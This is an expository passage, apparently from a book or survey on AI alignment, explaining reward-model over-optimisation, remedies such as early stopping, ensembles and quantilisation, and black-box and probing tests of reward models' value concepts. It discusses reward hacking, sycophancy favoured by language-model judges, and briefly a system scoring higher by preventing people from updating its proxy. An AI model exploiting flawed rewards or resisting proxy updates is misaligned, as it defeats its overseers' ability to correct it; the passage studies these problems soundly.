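Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the score on the true objective changes as optimisation against a proxy continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy's answers for a high proxy score and scored the results with the gold model.

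They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by d, the square root of the divergence. Two curves described the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

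The starting score is zero, and the constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a measures the early benefit of optimisation and b measures how quickly that benefit turns into harm. In both cases the gold score rises to a peak and then falls.

Calculus shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = a / 2b, where it equals a² / 4b. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. (A caption in the paper gives a / 2b as the maximum score for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the best-of-n score would peak at 1 when d was 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and all the gains would be gone when d reached 4.

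Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is probably inaccurate very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more preference data both gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, but the researchers compared only two sizes.

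Results for a single question can be much less regular than the average curve. In one of their examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a tornado, and it had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

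Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors more selection would keep raising the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues thought extremal Goodhart was mostly responsible, but they didn't test this directly. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect the errors depended on the value, since the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

The gold model is also only a substitute for people. If raters prefer polished answers that don't solve the problem, a gold model trained on their choices may give those answers high scores too, and the gold score could keep rising while the answers became less useful. The experiment measured the gap between two reward models, but not the gap between the raters' choices and what they wanted.

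### What researchers have found since

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the result supports the rise and fall in scores more strongly than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

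The effect of model size is less clear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises evidence that larger reward models give better gold scores and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimises less than a 1-billion-parameter one under direct methods. But it also cites research in which more capable agents were often better at exploiting flawed rewards. A larger model may learn a better proxy, find more of the proxy's flaws, or both.

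Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one by repeating the experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developers allow. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so allowing more divergence doesn't help when data is scarce. More data also helps only slowly. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 41%.

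The predicted dependence on data accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when they did. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The experiment selected or reweighted answers that the reference model had already written. It used no human labels and did not train a policy.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that the formula gives the right order of growth in a simplified setting. The proxy in their proof gives each answer its expected true reward, given the data. Optimising this proxy too far wastes effort but doesn't lower the expected true reward, because the proxy and the true reward are equal on average for any policy. Imperfect information alone therefore doesn't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Their proxies must also have given some answers higher scores than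 the data justified.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a decline much sooner after training began, in a language model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. The divergence was still below 0.01. The early accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, but on 320 questions the fully trained model was also 43 percentage points less accurate than the original. Researchers don't always calculate divergence in the same way, so the divergence reported here may not be comparable with the figures from Gao and colleagues. The result still suggests that developers shouldn't treat any particular divergence as safe without checking the model's answers.

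### Stopping early and using several reward models

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before the proxy reaches its maximum. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why this can work. Each policy is represented by a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and the points for all possible policies form a shape with flat faces. Moving in the direction that improves the proxy can also improve the true reward, as long as the two rewards point in roughly similar directions. But once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, and the direction that still improves the proxy may make the true reward worse. The paper includes a method for stopping before the true reward starts to fall.

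To stop at the right time, developers need some information about the true reward. Gao and colleagues could see when the score peaked because they had a gold model. Other developers have to pay for new human judgments during training, and raters who repeat their earlier mistakes may keep approving answers long after the answers stop improving. Stopping well before any likely peak is safer but gives up some of the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that a divergence penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance, although they warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

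Developers can also cap the score, which rules out the extreme scores behind the heavy-tailed failure. But some real values vary enormously. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give the system no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This works best when the models make different mistakes. In the example with normal errors, averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raises the expected value of an answer from 0.5 to 0.83 of its score. If half of each model's error variance comes from a shared mistake, the expected value is only 0.63 of the score, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.67. Reward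 models trained on the same raters' choices are likely to share the raters' mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite research showing that ensembles and pessimistic scores can reduce over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues, whose paper is among those cited, say in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Optimising less

Some researchers propose limiting how hard a system optimises the proxy, an approach called mild optimisation. One version is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser ranks the reference model's possible answers by proxy score, then picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1%.

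No answer can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model gives a disastrous answer one time in a million, the quantiliser does so at most one time in 10,000. The designers don't need to know which answers are disastrous or how badly the reward model overrates them.

This protection lowers the average value of the chosen answer. In the example with normal errors, a random choice from the top 1% has an average value of about 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000. The risk also adds up over repeated choices, so a system that makes 10,000 of them could give one disastrous answer on average. The guarantee is of little use if the reference model often behaves badly, or if it would almost never write the useful answers. A smaller top fraction allows larger gains but weakens the protection. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors also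 applies to quantilisers, so the expected gain can disappear as the fraction shrinks.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a more general argument for limiting optimisation. They consider agents that pursue a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe, and that preventing this by improving the proxy would require designers to supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent that acted at random on an energy grid's software would be unlikely to do much damage, because even getting a change accepted takes skill.

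They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable, though designers would still have to find that amount. This is consistent with the curves of Gao and colleagues, in which moderate optimisation was better than none. The catastrophe result is much stronger than anything in those curves, and comes close to the value fragility claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values would leave little of worth. Whether it applies in practice depends on how well its conditions describe real environments.

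### Updating the reward model

Developers can also correct the reward model as the policy changes, by collecting comparisons of the policy's new answers and retraining on them. For example, once the policy often tells users that a broken program is fine, raters who know the program is broken will see that answer and reject it.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model between them, the final gold score rises by

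b × d × log k

Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage, and it must fail if the stages become too short. Retraining also does not change the errors that a captures, such as ordinary noise in the scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

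Retraining on new comparisons can't correct mistakes that the raters don't notice. To correct those, developers would need other evidence, such as test results or reports from users weeks later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study updates to the proxy in their model of omitted goods. They assume that people can replace the proxy at regular intervals and that the system reduces one good only when it uses the freed resources for another. People can then benefit at every stage by choosing a proxy that measures the goods for which a small increase would currently help most. In the example with ten units, they would switch the proxy to the second good before it ran out.

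This works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. People also have to recognise which goods are running short, including those the proxy omits because they are hard to measure. The system must also let people update the proxy, although it may score higher on the current one by stopping them.

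## Testing value concepts from outside

Developers have to find out where a reward model goes wrong before they can correct it. One way is to test it using only its scores, without examining the network's internals. Researchers choose answers that should reveal something about the model's value concept, then compare the model's scores with people's judgments. They can test a finished assistant in much the same way by asking it questions. These tests are good at exposing mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that a model has the intended concept.

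### Scoring every one-word answer

Most tests use a sample of answers written by people or language models. Christian and colleagues avoided sampling by asking a question with very short answers: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. A token is a small unit of text, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a piece of computer code. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. This method, called exhaustive token search, always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

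Two of the reward models came from the same developer but gave very different results. In the one built on Gemma, "LOVE" had the highest score, followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". In the one built on Llama, the top three were versions of "freedom", and "opportunity" and "discovery" also scored high. The Gemma-based model also gave a high score to "sonder", an answer few people would give. A writer invented the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

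The lowest scores also differed. The Gemma-based model gave them mostly to insults and words for violence, which may be a trace of training for harmlessness, while the Llama-based model gave them mostly to fragments of computer code, which are useless as answers. But both models also gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups, including gay people and Black people. In the Llama-based model, a word for gay people scored lower than most of the code fragments.

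Christian and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this. If the names of these groups appear mostly in offensive answers that raters rejected, a reward model can learn to give the names low scores. They also searched for longer answers in the Gemma-based model, using a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers, both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst thing ever. A model that rated the group as bad should have given the word a high score as an answer for the worst thing ever. The low scores on both questions fit better with a learned penalty on the word itself. That penalty could still do harm, because an assistant trained on these scores might avoid mentioning the group even when it should.

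### Wording and word frequency

Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with lists in which experts had coded words as positive or negative. As expected, positive words scored higher as answers to the "greatest thing" question. In eight of the ten models, the scores also rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so good and excellent words differed more in score than bad and terrible ones. For "the worst thing ever", the average pattern reversed, but the reversal was clear in only five models.

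People show a similar framing effect. They pay more attention to the attractions when choosing between two holidays, and to the drawbacks when cancelling one. Developers usually ask raters which answer is better, so Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be worse at distinguishing degrees of harm. They did not test whether asking which answer is worse would help.

Many tokens scored low on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and some scored high on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". If the scores measured how good each thing is, a high score on one question would go with a low score on the other. But a reward model scores the answer, not the thing it names, and "depends" is a cautious reply to either question. Researchers therefore can't read a model's values directly from a list of its highest-scoring words.

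More common words also tended to score higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the effect. After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". It probably comes from the base model, which learned to give common words a high probability before any training on raters' preferences.

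### Comparing the scores with 1.8 million human choices

Christian and colleagues checked whether the rankings matched people's by using data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two Wikipedia items and asks which they rank higher. By January 2025, 12,515 users had made 1,805,124 comparisons among more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The website combines these comparisons into a single ranking with the Elo rating system used in chess. The researchers had the ten reward models score each item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

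Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29. If we ignore ties, that is agreement on about 64.5% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, or agreement on about 77.5% of pairs.

The models tended to put feelings and ideals near the top. "Unconditional love" came first in five of them, although "Sports bra" came first in another. People ranked the universe, nature and technology much higher than the models did. The largest differences involved sex and the item "Black people":

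| Item | Human rank | Average rank in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Agreement was especially poor among the 100 items that people ranked lowest, where τ was only 0.08, compared with 0.19 among the 100 they ranked highest. People put the Holocaust last, but most models placed it substantially higher. A reward model that ranks the worst things inaccurately could be a problem if developers rely on it to keep an assistant from doing serious harm.

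However, EloEverything is a rough standard. Its users are volunteers who don't represent the general population, and the website shows them pictures that the reward models don't get. Some items had appeared in thousands of comparisons and others in only six. The two questions also differ, since a person can rank gravity above most things without thinking of it as the greatest thing ever. These problems could explain much of the general disagreement, but they are a less convincing explanation for a gap of more than 6,000 places on "Black people", especially since a similar pattern appeared in the first experiment, which didn't use the website.

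### Biases that come from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between "love" and "freedom" came from the base models or was a quirk of two reward models. They used a psychologists' dictionary for measuring agency and communion in language. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". They scored these words in ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

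On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out a general bias toward certain words, which would have raised their scores on both kinds of question. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

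The difference had a Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the rankings follow a normal distribution, a random ranking from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61 or 62% of the time. The bias is moderate, and the two families overlap a great deal.

Christian and colleagues found other differences using a second dictionary, covering five moral concerns. Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But only the difference in care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may reflect how the models treat the words more than the values.

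The underlying language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words. The difference appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the base models, which had received no preference training.

To compare two language models directly, they treated the difference between them as a reward. The formula that direct preference optimisation reads backwards works for any two models, as long as neither gives zero probability to an answer the other can write. We can pretend that the second model is the result of training the first on some reward, and work out what that reward would have been:

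r = β × log(second model's probability / first model's probability) + c

Here β is again the strength of the divergence penalty, and c depends only on the prompt. The formula shows which answers training would have had to reward to turn Gemma into Llama, though nobody carried out such training.

The raw formula gives too much weight to answers that neither model would write. Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of one in a trillion in the first model and one in a billion in the second. The logarithm of the ratio between them is about 6.9. If "Freedom" goes from 5% to 40%, the logarithm is only about 2.1, although this change would be obvious to users. The researchers therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then gets about 0.47, and the meaningless token gets almost zero. As a check, they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words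 about authority, and the weighted measure picked out all ten.

With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models compared, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew as the models got larger.

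Finally, they tested whether preference training could remove the bias. They trained new reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference data and settings. In one experiment, they used about 77,000 pairs of answers and saved each model every 1,000 steps. The gap in agency and communion was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps. It then stayed about the same until training ended after more than 9,500 steps.

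The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data helped, and the Gemma- and Llama-based models came close together after roughly 100,000 pairs. That amount wasn't enough for every model. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, leaned even further towards communion, and its gap with the other two remained after more than 100,000 pairs. Two existing models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its bias.

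These experiments are good evidence that the base model causes part of the difference, because the researchers changed the base model and kept the training the same. The difference probably persists because few preference pairs require raters to choose between anything like love and freedom. Where the preference data don't determine an answer, a reward model may keep whatever it inherited from the base model. The standard for its value concept then comes partly from the people who wrote the base model's training text, even though developers usually describe the result as a model of the raters' preferences.

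One-word answers are a limited test. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer answers, but only in a few examples. A coding assistant whose reward model favours "freedom" might not fix programs any differently.

### What benchmarks measure

Developers more often test reward models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known correct answers. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used one. Each of its tests has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer, and the reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher. Its tests cover chat, reasoning and safety.

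*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among leading reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training, even though a good benchmark score should mean that the reward model trains a good assistant.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better test in *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished prompts from real conversations with AI systems. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. These prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Other prompts have several correct answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong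 answer, without strongly favouring one correct colour over another.

Leading reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on the second benchmark than on the first. The best model averaged 84% on the second benchmark, but scored only 66% on precise instructions. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which may mean some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

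They then tested how well the new benchmark predicted the results of using a reward model. In the first experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question from several standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers it selected.

The second experiment used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation. The starting policy scored 54.1 on a set of nine tests, and a comparable policy trained with direct preference optimisation scored 60.3. Very poor reward models produced worse policies. But reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the comparison policy, so benchmark scores in that range were little help in choosing among them.

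Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly helped when they and the policy came from different lines of models or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the method behind a high-scoring reward model rather than simply use the model itself.

The benchmark may predict results better for picking from 16 answers than for training, because picking doesn't change the policy, while training can move it towards answers that a fixed benchmark doesn't include.

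Benchmarks also need correct answers, which affects what they can measure. Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics question by hand. For factual accuracy, they kept an answer when two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, and checked only a sample themselves. They avoided safety questions on which users might reasonably disagree, which makes the scores more reliable but leaves out many of the cases where the choice of whose values to use matters most.

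### Changing one feature at a time

A benchmark can show that a reward model chose the wrong answer without showing why. For example, if the model prefers a polished page to a two-line fix, the cause could be length, style or content. Researchers can test each possible cause by changing only that feature of an answer.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of answers: length, use of lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to increase it, then rewrite the results to undo the increase. They compared the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view.

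The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same preference data and three general-purpose language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers often use in place of human judges. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models conflicted with the majority in more than 50% of pairs, which is worse than choosing at random.

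Lists were the least serious problem, because the models and people both strongly favored them. People chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often, but the language models used as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with language models could therefore make an assistant more sycophantic.

Averages can also be similar when individual choices differ. The reward models chose flattery at roughly the human rate, but disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of the pairs. If people choose the flattering answer half the time, a model that chose at random would disagree with them in 50% of pairs. The reward models were therefore only slightly better than chance at predicting when people would choose the flattering answer.

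Bharadwaj and colleagues found a possible source of these biases in 2,500 examples from the training data. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the equivalent case. These preferences may have been reasonable, since expert answers often contain technical terms, but a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's choices.

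Features like these help predict raters' choices. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten models extra data on each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and on whether it was a refusal. On Anthropic's preference data, a standard measure of how well the models separated chosen from rejected answers rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such shortcuts often give the right prediction, which helps explain why training doesn't remove them.

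To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, flattery or another of the features. Further training on these pairs reduced the average rate of conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models now penalised these two features more than people did. The training may have partly replaced one shortcut with another, since a reward model can learn that lists are bad instead of learning when they are useful.

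Scores on the first RewardBench hardly changed, so the method hadn't made the reward models worse in general. This also means the benchmark couldn't distinguish a reward model strongly biased towards vagueness from one that was much less biased.

The human majority is also an imperfect standard. Most judges were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom, and all of them read short English answers. A vague answer might please them for the same reason that a polished but useless page pleases the coding assistant's raters.

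### Giving language models a values questionnaire

An assistant doesn't normally output a score, so researchers test its value concepts by asking it questions. One approach uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circle of 19 human values, in which neighboring values tend to go together and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, people who care a lot about independence usually also like novelty but care less about conformity. Researchers have found this pattern in many cultures.

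In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave Schwartz's 57-question survey to six language models from 2023 and 2024. Each question describes a person and asks how similar the respondent is to that person, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave each model the survey 300 times with each of five prompts and compared the results with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

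The first test compared how models and people ranked values by importance. Many combinations of model and prompt came close to the human order, with correlations above 0.8. The main exception was GPT-4 with a plain prompt, which ranked following rules first (people ranked it 16th) and caring for people close to you 18th (people ranked it first).

They then tested whether the values went together as they do in people. They calculated the correlation between every pair of values and drew a map on which strongly correlated values are close together. Human data give a rough circle. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances that remained. A smaller number means a better match:

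| Model | Plain prompt | Given a surname | Given one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The plain prompt asked the model to answer for itself. The second told it to answer as someone with a particular surname and title, such as Ms. The third told it to answer as a person who holds one specific value, such as protecting the natural environment. These results are for the setting with the least randomness.

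The models matched people best when the prompt named a value. Although the prompt didn't mention the other 18 values, most of the models rated the named value's neighbours on the circle highly and those further away lower. This suggests that they had learned which values tend to occur together in people. It doesn't show that the assistant itself has a human-like set of values, because a model can complete the survey for a person whose values don't guide its own answers, just as a novelist can write convincingly about a character who cares only about power.

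The poor match with the plain prompt is also hard to interpret, because the models gave nearly the same answers each time, and correlations between ratings that barely vary mean little. Rozen and colleagues thought these answers probably reflected quirks of the training data more than a coherent set of values.

Another experiment, in *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations*, tested whether two copies of the same model could communicate about values. One copy described a value in a particular kind of relationship, and the other had to identify it. The copies generally succeeded, but did worst with values of self-enhancement, especially in close, sharing relationships. Success shows that the copies use the same concepts, but both could have learned versions that people wouldn't recognise.

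### Do a model's choices add up to a utility function?

Researchers can test a model's values by making it choose between outcomes instead of asking how much it cares about each value. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models' choices across many scenarios fit a utility function, a single scale on which the preferred outcome always has the higher number. No such scale exists if a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A stricter test is whether the model also values a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility requires.

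*Utility Engineering* reports that models' choices become more coherent as they become more capable. It takes this as a sign that models develop values nobody deliberately gave them, and warns that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to control those values.

Other researchers doubt that a model's answers to such questions are stable enough to reveal its values. Christian and colleagues (2026) note this disagreement and cite a paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell whose title describes the results of testing language models for cultural values as "randomness, not representation". Rozen and colleagues cite earlier work by Kovač and colleagues, who found that the values ChatGPT expressed depended heavily on context and argued against treating a model as one person. Rozen and colleagues also found that changing the prompt moved caring for others from near the bottom of GPT-4's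 list of values to near the top.

The two positions are partly compatible. A model could make coherent choices when researchers ask one way and different but equally coherent choices when they ask another way. A utility function fitted to the first set of choices would describe that set accurately but predict the model's behavior elsewhere poorly. To support the stronger claim, the same function would have to predict choices across different wordings and in tasks where the model acts rather than just stating a preference.

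A model can have a stable utility function and still have the wrong values. For example, a coding assistant that always prefers the longer answer has coherent preferences, because it can rank every answer by length. Coherence makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, but it isn't evidence that the model has the values its designers intended.

### What agreement on tested cases leaves open

A reward model that passed every test could still be scoring answers by whether raters would approve of them rather than by how helpful they are. Only cases that people misjudge can show which rule the model uses, as with the two reporters in the SmartVault.

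For the coding assistant, such cases are easy to create. Researchers can write a broken but convincing answer, confirm that raters approve of it, run the code to show that it fails, and see how the reward model scores it. A high score would be strong evidence that the reward model tracks rater approval. A low score would be less conclusive, because the reward model might still be tracking what a more careful rater would approve of.

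The number of possible answers is a more basic limit. Exhaustive search was possible for single-token answers, but a vocabulary of 256,000 gives about 66 billion two-token answers. Longer answers require sampling, which can miss rare failures. If a reward model passed all of 1,865 randomly chosen tests, we could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 1 in 620 similar ones. That is a good result for everyday use, but less reassuring for training, because training can make a rare mistake common.

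Testing one feature at a time has a similar limit. If adding jargon raises the score, the reward model responds to jargon, or at least to something that changed along with it. If the score doesn't rise, we have ruled out only that shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues could test for flattery because people already knew about it, but researchers can't use this method to test for a shortcut they haven't thought of.

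## Looking for value concepts inside models

If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can record the network's activity while it reads an answer, as well as examine its scores and answers. They can then look for a pattern in that activity that changes with how helpful or harmful the answer is, and alter the pattern to see whether the output changes.

Most of this research treats a model's activity at each layer as a point in space. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, that activity is a list of 4,096 numbers, so the space has 4,096 dimensions. A value direction is a direction in this space along which a value concept appears to vary. For example, descriptions of kind acts might lie further along it than descriptions of cruel ones. Finding such a direction is evidence that the network contains the information. Researchers have to intervene on the activity to learn whether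 the model uses that information, and they have to compare the direction with people's judgments to learn whether it matches the human concept.

### Reading and changing a direction

The simplest way to find a value direction is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of examples and average the activity for each set:

direction = average activity for good actions − average activity for bad actions

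The score for a new sentence, called its projection, is found by multiplying each number in the network's activity on that sentence by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum, but training adjusts the probe's numbers until the sum predicts a set of labels as well as possible, without changing the network.

Both methods only read the activity. In steering, researchers change it by adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

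new activity = activity + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. In ablation, they remove whatever part of the activity lies along the direction:

new activity = activity − (activity · u) u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, and the dot stands for the projection.

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for concepts without choosing them in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large set of features, each with its own direction, using only a small fraction at a time. It might represent 4,096 numbers with 16,384 features, of which 256 are active for any one input. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it responds to.

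### A probe that is right for the wrong reason

Suppose the coding assistant's activity consists of only two numbers. The first is 1 if an answer's code works and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 4 if the answer is polished and −4 if it is plain. A researcher wants to find a direction for "works", but in their examples, all the working answers are polished and all the broken ones are plain.

The average activity is (1, 4) for working answers and (−1, −4) for broken ones, so the difference of means is (2, 8). The researcher labels an answer "works" if its projection is above zero:

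| Answer | In the original examples? | Activity | Projection | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, polished | Yes | (1, 4) | 34 | Works |
| Broken, plain | Yes | (−1, −4) | −34 | Broken |
| Broken, polished | No | (−1, 4) | 30 | Works |
| Working, plain | No | (1, −4) | −30 | Broken |

The probe labels all the original examples correctly and all the new ones incorrectly. Training a linear probe on the same examples, starting from zero, would give the same direction, because nothing in the data separates working from polished. A probe that read only the first number would get all four cases right, so the network does contain the information.

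An ablation can expose the problem too. The researcher can find the direction for polish by contrasting polished and plain answers that work equally often. Ablating it sets the second number to zero, and the projections of the original examples shrink from 34 and −34 to 2 and −2, so nearly all of the probe's score came from polish. But if the assistant tells users their code works whenever the first number is positive, the ablation wouldn't change what it tells them, because only the probe relies on polish.

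### From abstract values to concrete decisions

Real models have thousands of unlabeled numbers, so researchers often can't tell what a probe detects until they test it on different data. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on abstract descriptions of values and tested them on stories. They studied ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

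For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 about other things. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o rated every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The probes learned to predict these ratings. The sentences about a value had to name it, so a probe for curiosity could have done well just by detecting the word "curiosity". But a story can show curiosity without using the word, as in one of the paper's examples, where children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it.

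In all six models, stories about a value generally got higher scores from the matching probe than from the other nine. This is good evidence that the probes found more than the names of the values. The probes also worked on text in which the models reasoned about decisions, but that test is weaker. The models were prompted to analyse each situation from the perspective of human values, so they may have named the values in their answers.

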